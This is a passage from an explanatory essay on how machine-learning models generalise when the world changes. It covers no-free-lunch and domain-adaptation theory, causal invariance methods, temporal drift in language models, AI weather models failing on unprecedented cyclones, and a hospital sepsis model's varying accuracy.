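People have to find a fault before they can fix it. The health score looked fair when checked against costs, which is how an industry review had judged the ten most widely used programs of this type. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause because they had the program's inputs, outputs and target, as well as the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial product. Mullainathan accepts this, and wrote in 2019 that his optimism depended on regulation that didn't yet exist. Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test their programs, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it.

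Someone also has to choose the new target. Obermeyer and colleagues could defend each of their three targets as a measure of who would benefit from extra care, but the choice among them changed who got it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sendhil Mullainathan Says AI Can Counter Human Biases*, Mullainathan says that whether AI promotes equity will depend on the intentions and knowledge of the people who build it. O'Neil similarly thinks people have to put better values into models, and she and Mullainathan differ mainly in how hopeful they are that people will do it.

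A better prediction target isn't always enough. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) argues that more accurate predictions of crime won't settle most of the ethical concerns about policing, and that a technical fix can "paper over a system that needs fundamental change".

The health score was also unusually easy to repair, since it was a single number with one explicit target. A chatbot has no single column of data that holds its assumptions about nurses or immigrants, so trying to retrain its values is a harder test of Mullainathan's claim.

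## The view that it depends on what stays the same

The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock could not have learned from its data that someone might change the clock. Many learning theorists and researchers who study causation think every learning system has this limit. In their view, data alone never justify a conclusion about a changed world. Someone has to assume that part of the old world persists, and a model will work in the new one only as far as that assumption is right.

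### Hume and the no-free-lunch theorem

The philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Experience can't justify this expectation, because relying on experience already assumes that the past is a guide. Hume called the missing premise the uniformity of nature. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) connects this premise to the assumption in machine learning that a rule fitting enough training examples will also fit new ones.

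In the 1990s, the American researcher David Wolpert gave the problem a mathematical form in his "no-free-lunch" theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, you guess whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories, from three tasty bowls to three bad ones, and 128 possible rules for guessing. Whichever rule you pick, it guesses perfectly in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is always wrong in the last one. Its average error is therefore

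(1 × 0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1 × 1) / 8 = ½

So "expect more of the same" does no better on average than "expect the opposite". Wolpert proved something similar for classification. Averaged over all possible relations between inputs and answers, weighted equally, every algorithm has the same error on inputs missing from its training data.

Giving every history equal weight amounts to assuming that each bowl is a fresh coin toss, so earlier bowls carry no information about later ones and nobody could learn anything. Wolpert wrote that he wasn't claiming that algorithms perform equally well in practice, though some people take the result to mean that they are all equally good. He was arguing that a preference for one algorithm needs some justification besides the data. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this even to the scientific habit of testing a hypothesis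 on held-back data.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert hasn't justified his equal weighting either. They accept a weaker conclusion, that any algorithm using only data will fail in some situation where another would succeed. But most standard algorithms also need a person to choose a family of possible models for the problem, and theory can show that an algorithm makes good use of that choice. This seems logically right to me, though the user must still defend the choice for each problem.

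There is also some evidence that the usual choices suit the real world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that real datasets compress well, whereas almost none would if every possible dataset were equally likely. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, which helps explain why they succeed on so many problems. But a preference for simplicity doesn't show when a pattern will end. For example, after twelve years of news about Pope Francis, the simplest prediction was that such news would continue, even though his papacy was about to end.

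### A limit on error in a changed world

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what has to persist for a model to keep working. One of their examples is a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' email (the source, S) and then gives to a new user (the target, T). Let ε_S(h) be the share of the current users' messages that a filter h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) the share for the new user. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, every filter h in the chosen family satisfies

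ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error ε_S(h) is what ordinary training tries to reduce.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the messages themselves differ, ignoring which of them are spam. Take any two filters in the family and compare how often they disagree on the old mail and on the new mail. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|

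If the new user gets a lot of mail in Portuguese, two filters that agree on English messages may often disagree on hers, which makes d large. Developers can estimate the divergence without knowing which of her messages are spam. They commonly approximate it by training another classifier to tell the old messages from hers, and the more accurate that classifier is, the larger the divergence.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single filter in the family could achieve on both sets of mail:

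λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

If the new user wants newsletters that everyone else reports as spam, no single filter can satisfy them all, and λ is large.

The proof compares h with h*, the filter with the lowest combined error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two filters disagree on the new mail. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement on the old mail. They can disagree on the old mail only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

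Concept shift increases λ. Suppose the new user gets the same kinds of mail as everyone else, so d is zero, but disagrees with the others about 30% of it. Any filter must be wrong about each of those messages for either the new user or the others, so λ is at least 0.3. A filter that was perfect for the old users will be wrong 30% of the time for the new one, no matter how much old mail the company collected.

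Nobody can calculate λ without some correct answers from the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this type inevitably contain a term that can't be estimated. Developers can measure how much the inputs have changed, but they have to assume that the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, and a model's actual error may be much lower.

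Some developers try to shrink the divergence by training a network to represent old and new inputs in the same way. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a counterexample in which this matching succeeds and the source error is low, but the model still fails on the target. A spam filter could fail this way if its network matched the new user's genuine mail with the old users' spam.

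A few labelled messages from the new user help a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted mixture of errors, with weight α on the new user's messages and 1 − α on the old ones. The mixture differs from the true target error by at most

(1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ)

Raising α makes the assumptions about the past matter less, but it also makes the filter depend on a few examples. The best α depends on how many new labels there are and how much the two users' mail differs.

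### What no algorithm can guarantee

Without labels from the new setting, even reasonable assumptions may not be enough. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined covariate shift, the assumption that the correct answer to each input stays the same. They proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under this assumption, even if the old and new inputs are also similar, or if some model in the family does well on both.

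The simplest obstacle is a kind of input that the old data lack. Suppose 40% of new cases are of this kind and have yes-or-no answers, and imagine two worlds with identical old data but opposite answers to these cases. An algorithm would produce the same model in both worlds, and each answer the model gave to an unfamiliar case would be right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates from these cases would therefore add up to 40% across the two worlds, so in at least one world it would get at least 20% of all new cases wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a general version of this argument. More old data or a better network wouldn't help.

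In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target are related. They also describe settings where most of that data can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are often much cheaper to collect.

These theorems rule out guarantees but don't imply that models usually fail. Real Portuguese spam probably has much in common with English spam, but a developer who relies on that similarity is making an assumption they can't confirm from the English mail.

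### Reweighting old data

If only the mix of cases has changed, and the old data include enough of every kind, developers can correct for the change. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases from group A and 20% of cases from group B. Its developer trained it on 900 A cases and 100 B cases, and tests it on the same mix. The test shows an error of

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

If equal numbers from each group then use the model, the error rises to 12.5%, although the model is no worse for either group.

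Importance weighting corrects the estimate by counting each old case according to how much more or less common its kind has become:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

The weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. With these weights, the old cases count as 500 from each group, and the weighted error is the correct 12.5%. The developer can also use the weights during training, so that a mistake on a B case counts nine times as much as one on an A case. This may reduce errors on B, but it may also increase errors on A.

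The drawback is that 100 B cases now have to stand in for 500, so any oddities among them count five times over. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The 1,000 weighted cases therefore provide only about as much information as 360 ordinary ones. With 999 A cases and one B case, the effective sample would be about 4. With no B cases, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and the developer would have no evidence about B to reweight.

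Reweighting does not correct for concept shift. Suppose the correct answers for group B change, and the model now errs on 40% of B cases. If the two groups have equal shares, the true error is 22.5%, but the estimate from the reweighted old data is still 12.5% because the labels show what used to be correct. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the model on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

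### Looking for causes

Economists have long worried about which relations will hold after a change. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas criticised using past statistical relations to predict the effects of new policies. Inflation and unemployment, for example, had often moved in opposite directions, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that such relations depend on what people expect the government to do. Once workers expect higher inflation, they ask for higher wages, and the old relation breaks down. He wanted economists to build models from things that a policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

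The sandwich shop's software, which had learned that Fridays were busy, had a similar weakness. Software that predicted sales from the number of people in the offices would probably have kept working, because those people had made Fridays busy.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this kind of stability to find causes. They start with data from several environments, such as measurements before and after an experiment. They assume that the outcome Y depends on its direct causes X_S in the same way in every environment e:

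Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, noiseᵉ)

The function g and the distribution of the noise have to stay the same, but the inputs can change in any way. The method goes through the possible sets of inputs and rejects any set whose relation to Y differs between environments. The inputs that appear in all the remaining sets are, with high probability, causes of Y.

In one of their examples, the activity of a gene varied more after researchers had disabled other genes. The relation between this gene's activity and that of a second gene showed no significant change, so the second gene remained a plausible cause. But the guarantee assumes that the experiments did not interfere with Y directly, so the method rules out one kind of concept shift by assumption.

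An image has no ready-made list of possible causes, only pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on photographs of cows on a beach. They call a correlation spurious if people don't expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. Their method, known as IRM, compares environments. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures, and 90% in another's, the best use of the colour green differs between the two countries, but the best use of a cow's shape should not. IRM therefore looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

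Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + μ (∂Rₑ(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)²]

where Rₑ(f) is the model's loss in environment e and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when rescaling the model's output slightly would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Ignoring unstable clues can be expensive, as a small example from the same paper shows. Think of X₁ as exposure to a toxin, Y as the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ as a symptom of that illness:

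X₁ = N(0, σ²), Y = X₁ + N(0, σ²), X₂ = Y + N(0, 1)

Here N(0, σ²) is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ². With σ² = 10, the best prediction of Y is about 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂, which relies almost entirely on the symptom. Its average squared error is 0.91. Predicting from exposure alone gives an error of 10, but that formula stays the same when σ² changes.

Suppose a clinic changes its equipment and every symptom reading goes up by 10. The symptom formula's error rises to about 84, while the error of the causal formula, which uses exposure, stays at 10. If the readings had gone up by only 2, the symptom formula would still have been better, with an error of about 4.2. The causal formula is more accurate only when the readings rise by more than about 3.3.

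IRM has not worked as well as its inventors hoped. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that it can fail catastrophically unless the test data are similar enough to the training data, even though it was designed to handle test data that differ. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can miss the stable relation even in very simple problems based on the original examples. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reported that no existing algorithm for this purpose had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

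The problem may not be limited to IRM. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they identified the inputs that most clearly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and former smoking, but not high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause. They then tested the models on groups of people or institutions absent from the training data. In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were more accurate than models that used only the likely causes.

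Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets where the gap was largest. Many of the supposedly causal inputs related to the outcome differently in different groups, while many of the other inputs had a stable relation to it. This suggests that some causes were missing or mislabelled. In a simulation where the non-causal relations reversed, the causal model performed better. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their results contradict only the idea that the theory's assumptions hold in data like theirs, not the theory itself. That criticism still holds despite the reply, since even experts who consulted the research literature could not reliably pick the stable inputs in advance.

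Partial causal knowledge may be more useful alongside a few new labels. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider a model that predicts skin cancer and moves to patients with different skin tones. Researchers may know that one symptom will look different in the new patients but be unsure about another. They can train one model with the uncertain symptom and one without it, then use a small sample of new patients to choose between them. For linear models, the number of new patients needed is roughly

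log(number of candidate models) / Δ

where Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and its rivals. With far fewer patients than this, no algorithm can choose reliably. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge helps most when the world has changed a lot.

People may want to change a relation even if it is stable. In the firm that promoted men over equally good women, being a man was a cause of promotion. A method that selects stable causes would keep that relation as long as the managers behaved the same way.

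### Must a robust system learn causes?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what a system must have learned if it already copes with many changes. They measured how well a system copes by its regret, δ, which is how much worse its decisions turn out on average than the best possible decisions. They proved that if δ is small across a large enough set of changes, the system must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data. The errors in that model shrink to zero as δ approaches zero.

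The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the system's decisions. A researcher mixes two changes to the environment in different proportions and finds the point where the system switches from one decision to another. For an optimal system, both decisions have the same expected payoff at that point, which gives an equation for the probabilities in the environment. From enough switching points, the researcher can work out the probabilities and which variables cause which.

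Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did equally well would need the same knowledge.

Old records may not contain that knowledge. In general, a table of how often an illness and a symptom occur together fits equally well whether the illness causes the symptom or the symptom causes the illness. But a drug that suppresses the symptom will cure the patient only in the second case. Unless the training data include experiments, or someone adds further assumptions, a system cannot distinguish the two cases. So the theorem partly supports the view that successful systems learn more than surface correlations, but it does not guarantee that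 ordinary training will produce such systems.

The theorem also has demanding conditions. The system must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decisions must not affect the environment. A system that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions.

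In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the subject is new goals instead of new environments. The paper proves that a system which can reliably achieve many goals, each with up to n steps, must contain a predictive model of its environment. If an action leads to some result with probability P, the error in the system's implicit estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

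where δ is now the system's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible system. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07. Systems that pursue only immediate results need no such model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to systems that act partly at random and can observe only part of their environment.

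The 2025 theorem assumes that the probabilities in the environment never change. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. If two variables always change together, a system can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know the direction of causation if someone began to control one of the variables directly.

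## How performance falls when the world changes

The theorems on changed environments describe what a model would need to know to cope with change, but not how well existing models cope. Researchers have tested existing models on changed conditions, such as text from later years and storms stronger than any in the training data. Some of the losses in performance were small and others severe, and better methods have eliminated only some of them.

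### Web text from one year to the next

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used three large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining. The longest runs from 2013 to 2025. For every year in each collection, they trained a separate language model from scratch on that year's text alone. They gave every model the same design, with 411 million weights, and trained each on about 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested the models on text from the other years.

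Some years' text is harder to predict than others', whatever the model. To allow for this, write L(s, t) for the average loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

which is how much worse the model does than one trained on the test year itself.

In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when a model was trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than in the reverse case, so a 2015 model would typically do worse on text from 2020 than a 2020 model would on text from 2015. A likely reason is that people in 2020 were still writing about 2015. Users are always in the harder case, because they use a model after it has been trained.

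Changes in the world explain only part of this. All three collections draw on the archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that began to cover many more websites in 2017. That year, the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply than in any other year. Signs of machine-written text also rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Commercial chatbots are much larger than these models and learn from many years of text at once, so their performance may fall by more or less than the experiment suggests.

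*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a news-summarising model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later articles, the 2012 model's perplexity was about 30% higher. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so its loss was about 0.26 higher. The models were small by current standards, with at most 770 million weights.

### How long a test score stays useful

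A model's loss on web text can rise without its performance falling on every task. Thomas and colleagues gave two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, test questions sorted by year. Scores were lower for more recent articles on a task about which papers a scientific article cites, but higher for more recent stories on questions about the news. The models didn't change between questions, and the news stories ended in 2020, years before the models were released, so these trends reflect differences between the questions and not the models' age.

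Developers usually combine results on questions from many years into a single score, which hides such trends. To find out how much this matters, Thomas and colleagues tested 19 openly available models on 12 dated datasets. Six of the 19 were versions of other models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The tasks included classifying patents, identifying the causes of software vulnerabilities and matching court decisions to the cases they cite. The researchers tried to predict each model's next score from its earlier ones. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points.

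| Prediction | Error for the next year | Error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Most recent score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Repeating the latest score predicted the next year's score almost as well as the best forecasting method did. When predictions used the score from only one earlier year, errors grew steadily with the age of that score.

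Even a difference of one percentage point can change which model a developer chooses. In sorting scientific papers by subject, the average of past scores was highest for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of those years, but the average still included scores from before Qwen overtook Llama.

The effect was larger for programming. On LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems with release dates, predicting the next month's score from the average of past scores gave an error of 15.5 points, compared with 8.5 when using only the latest score. Models may have seen some of the older problems in training, which would make their early scores too high. But the latest score was still clearly the better predictor when Thomas and colleagues used only problems released after each model's training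 cutoff.

### Blending and extrapolating old models

If scores follow trends, perhaps the weights do too. A developer with a series of models from past months could try to work out next month's weights before next month's data exist. Madaan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first blends past weights:

w̃ = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₜwₜ

where the α's are positive and add up to 1. The second continues the latest change:

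w̃ = wₜ + α(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

Here α sets how far to extend a weight's recent change. If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.53 over the last month, α = 1 would raise it by another 0.03, to 0.56.

The researchers trained each model starting from the previous one, which keeps successive sets of weights close together, to give these methods a fair chance. They chose α using only past data. The table shows average accuracy over the following years on four tasks: guessing gender from American yearbook photos, sorting news headlines by topic, sorting scientific papers by subject from their titles, and identifying land use in satellite images.

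| Model | Yearbooks | Headlines | Papers | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest weights | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of past weights | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolated weights | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| One model trained on all data so far | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |

Averaging and extrapolation both did worse than the latest weights on every task. IRM, designed to find features that stay reliable across environments, also scored below the latest model. A few methods did slightly better than the latest model on a single task, but none did so consistently. The best simple trick, shrinking all the latest weights by a few per cent, reduced perplexity on news text but made no real difference on the four tasks in the table.

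Extrapolation fails partly because many different sets of weights can make a network compute the same thing, so a change in the weights may reflect an accident of training rather than a trend in the world. In a simulation where the true relation changed smoothly, extrapolation worked for a linear model, which has only one best set of weights, but not for a small neural network. Madaan and colleagues also tried choosing α using future data. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so moving the weights backwards would have been better than continuing the trend. Earlier researchers reported success with a related method, but they used data from the period they were trying to predict.

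These results favour the view that generalising to the future depends on assumptions about what stays the same. Using the latest model also means assuming that next month will resemble this one, and when change is gradual, it is hard to find an assumption that works better.

### Storms stronger than any in the data

A model can encounter unfamiliar cases even when the world has not changed, because some events are so rare that the records contain no example of them. Meteorologists call such an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible.

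Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

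The pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm gets stronger. From one copy of the data, researchers removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data. To check whether any drop in performance came from having less data, they removed a random quarter from another copy but kept all the strong storms. They trained 25 networks in total, five on each version of the data.

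The networks were tested on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Networks trained on the full data forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. Networks trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about equally well. Networks trained without strong cyclones failed badly, forecasting pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

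Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. The researchers made 255 forecasts of the storm with networks trained on the full data and 255 with networks trained without strong cyclones, varying the networks and starting conditions slightly. Almost all the forecasts from the networks trained on the full data reached Category 5. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none took its central pressure below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster relying on these networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. They were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones.

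### Precedents from other places

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, and tested the networks on Category 5 storms in that ocean. These networks did much better than the ones trained without any strong cyclones. They forecast that every test storm would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. They matched the networks trained on everything for 3 of the 13 Pacific storms but were less accurate overall, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

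The network applied what it had learned in one ocean to another. This result is better than it may sound, because the inputs contain clues to location and the network could have learned that violent storms happen only in certain places.

However, the precedent had to be the right kind of storm. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these didn't help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs mostly from contrasts between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

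In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours. The training data for two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, contained no more than 33 mm in 12 hours for that area, yet both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought at least as much rain. They fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data in which rainfall from those storms never exceeded 30 mm in 12 hours, leaving the Dubai records unchanged. The fine-tuned model forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for Dubai, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

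So an event can be unprecedented in one place and still be well represented in a model's data. Dubai's past contained nothing like this rain, which is a problem for the view that models only repeat the past. But the models seem to have learned the intensity from other regions' data, and neither study found that they could predict it from weaker storms. If that is generally true, adding data from other regions may help more than adding more decades of ordinary weather from the same region.

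A few precedents in the training data may not be enough, either. GraphCast had trained on a storm of the same type with 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. For five later storms with about 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. One possible reason is that such storms are rare. Another is that these networks tend to blur small, intense features, because a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the rain was forecast and one where it fell.

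### Whether newer weather models cure the problem

FourCastNet is an older model, which Sun and colleagues chose partly because it takes little compute to train. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on nearly 250,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020. Overall, most of the AI models forecast temperature more accurately than HRES, a leading European physics-based model, and all of them forecast wind more accurately. But HRES forecast the records more accurately at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the old record. HRES is based on physical equations that also apply to unprecedented weather.

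Those AI models were trained to give one best forecast, which encourages blurring. Newer ones produce many possible forecasts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three of them with a physics-based system on 178 tropical cyclones. The best, FGN, gave better forecasts of a cyclone's position for about 90% of the storms they could compare from 2025, but it still underestimated the strongest winds.

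FGN may have inherited part of that weakness from ERA5, which underestimates the winds in cyclones. Its developers trained it on ERA5 first, then fine-tuned it on data with stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength, which suggests that the fine-tuning did not fully replace the earlier pattern.

Training on better records seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on both global weather data and a database of past cyclones. On average, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts issued at least a day later. This is a large improvement for storms that resemble past ones, but the test did not withhold the strongest storms from training.

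Another approach is to simulate events missing from the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They adjusted these changes step by step until a weather model turned Fiona towards the American east coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data. This data would be only as reliable as the weather model that produced it.

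### A sepsis warning in other hospitals

Failures like these also happen in hospitals. Epic, an American company that makes medical records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A common measure of such a model is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

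Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, based on studies at three sites. Outside researchers began publishing less favorable results in 2021. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Chance explains almost none of the variation in the combined results. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they record and define sepsis, but these figures don't show which differences mattered.

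Epic has since replaced that version with a second one, which hundreds of American hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, and staff had to deal with many false alarms. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

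An example with invented numbers shows why local tests matter even when the AUROC is good. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. In a hospital where 50 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 40 of them and 95 patients without it, so 30% of alerts are correct. If only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 16 of them and 98 patients without it, and the share of correct alerts falls to 14%. The AUROC is the same in both hospitals, but nurses in the second have more reason to ignore the alerts.

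### Noticing the decline

Developers can detect such problems by monitoring a model's inputs or its errors. Inputs are easier to monitor because the developer doesn't need to know the correct answers. A developer can use a classifier to compare this month's cases with the training data, as with the spam filter's old and new mail. But a difference may be harmless, and this check will miss concept shift, such as a change of Pope.

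Tracking a model's errors can reveal concept shift, but someone has to supply the correct answers, and these may arrive late. A bank might wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Small samples are also noisy. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 cases will typically differ from 90% by about 3 points by chance. With 400 cases, the typical difference is still 1.5 points, so a real fall of 3 points can be hard to spot in a single week's sample.

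Developers can make better use of the answers they do have by dating their test sets. Thomas and colleagues recommend keeping the date of every example, reporting scores by period and giving recent results more weight. They also found that recent tests can help developers decide what to train on. In one experiment, they pretrained models on either all web text up to a given date or only the last five years of it. The recent text usually gave better predictions of the next year's web pages and medical abstracts, but had no clear advantage for scientific preprints. Testing on the latest year's data identified the better option in 97% of cases. For web pages, testing on five-year-old data did so only 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

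A single retraining schedule may not suit every model. Retraining at fixed intervals is simple. Retraining only when scores on recent cases fall below some limit avoids unnecessary work, but it requires a steady supply of newly labeled cases. If experts have to label them, recent examples may be the best use of their time. When Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a model to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities, accuracy on the next year's cases was 2.63 points higher with examples from the latest year than with the same number drawn from all earlier years.

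None of these methods works well for very rare events. Sun and colleagues had only 20 Category 5 storms from six years to test on, and average accuracy on global weather did not reveal that some of their networks would fail on those storms. A developer who relies on monitoring to catch such errors will discover them during a disaster. It is safer to train a trial version of the model without the most extreme cases, then test it on them before anyone relies on the model.

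## Whether a model can produce ideas its data lacked

Researchers could withhold strong cyclones from a weather model's training data to test whether it would predict an event unlike any it had seen. They can run a similar test for ideas by training a language model only on text from before a discovery and checking whether it makes the discovery itself.

In February 2026, an interviewer at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, what would convince him that AI had reached general intelligence. Hassabis suggested a version of this test, in which a system is trained on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. In the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he says that today's systems couldn't do this and that success is probably still a few years away.

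Researchers have also outlined a more formal procedure, the Einstein Test. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough, without telling the developers which, and collect the knowledge available just before it. A testing team would describe the puzzles scientists faced at the time, without stressing clues whose importance became clear only later. The system could ask for experiments, and the team would supply any results that scientists of the period could have obtained. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

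### Models trained on old text

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern chatbot to ignore everything after a certain year, such as 1911, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect. Developers therefore train vintage language models from scratch, using only text from before a chosen date.

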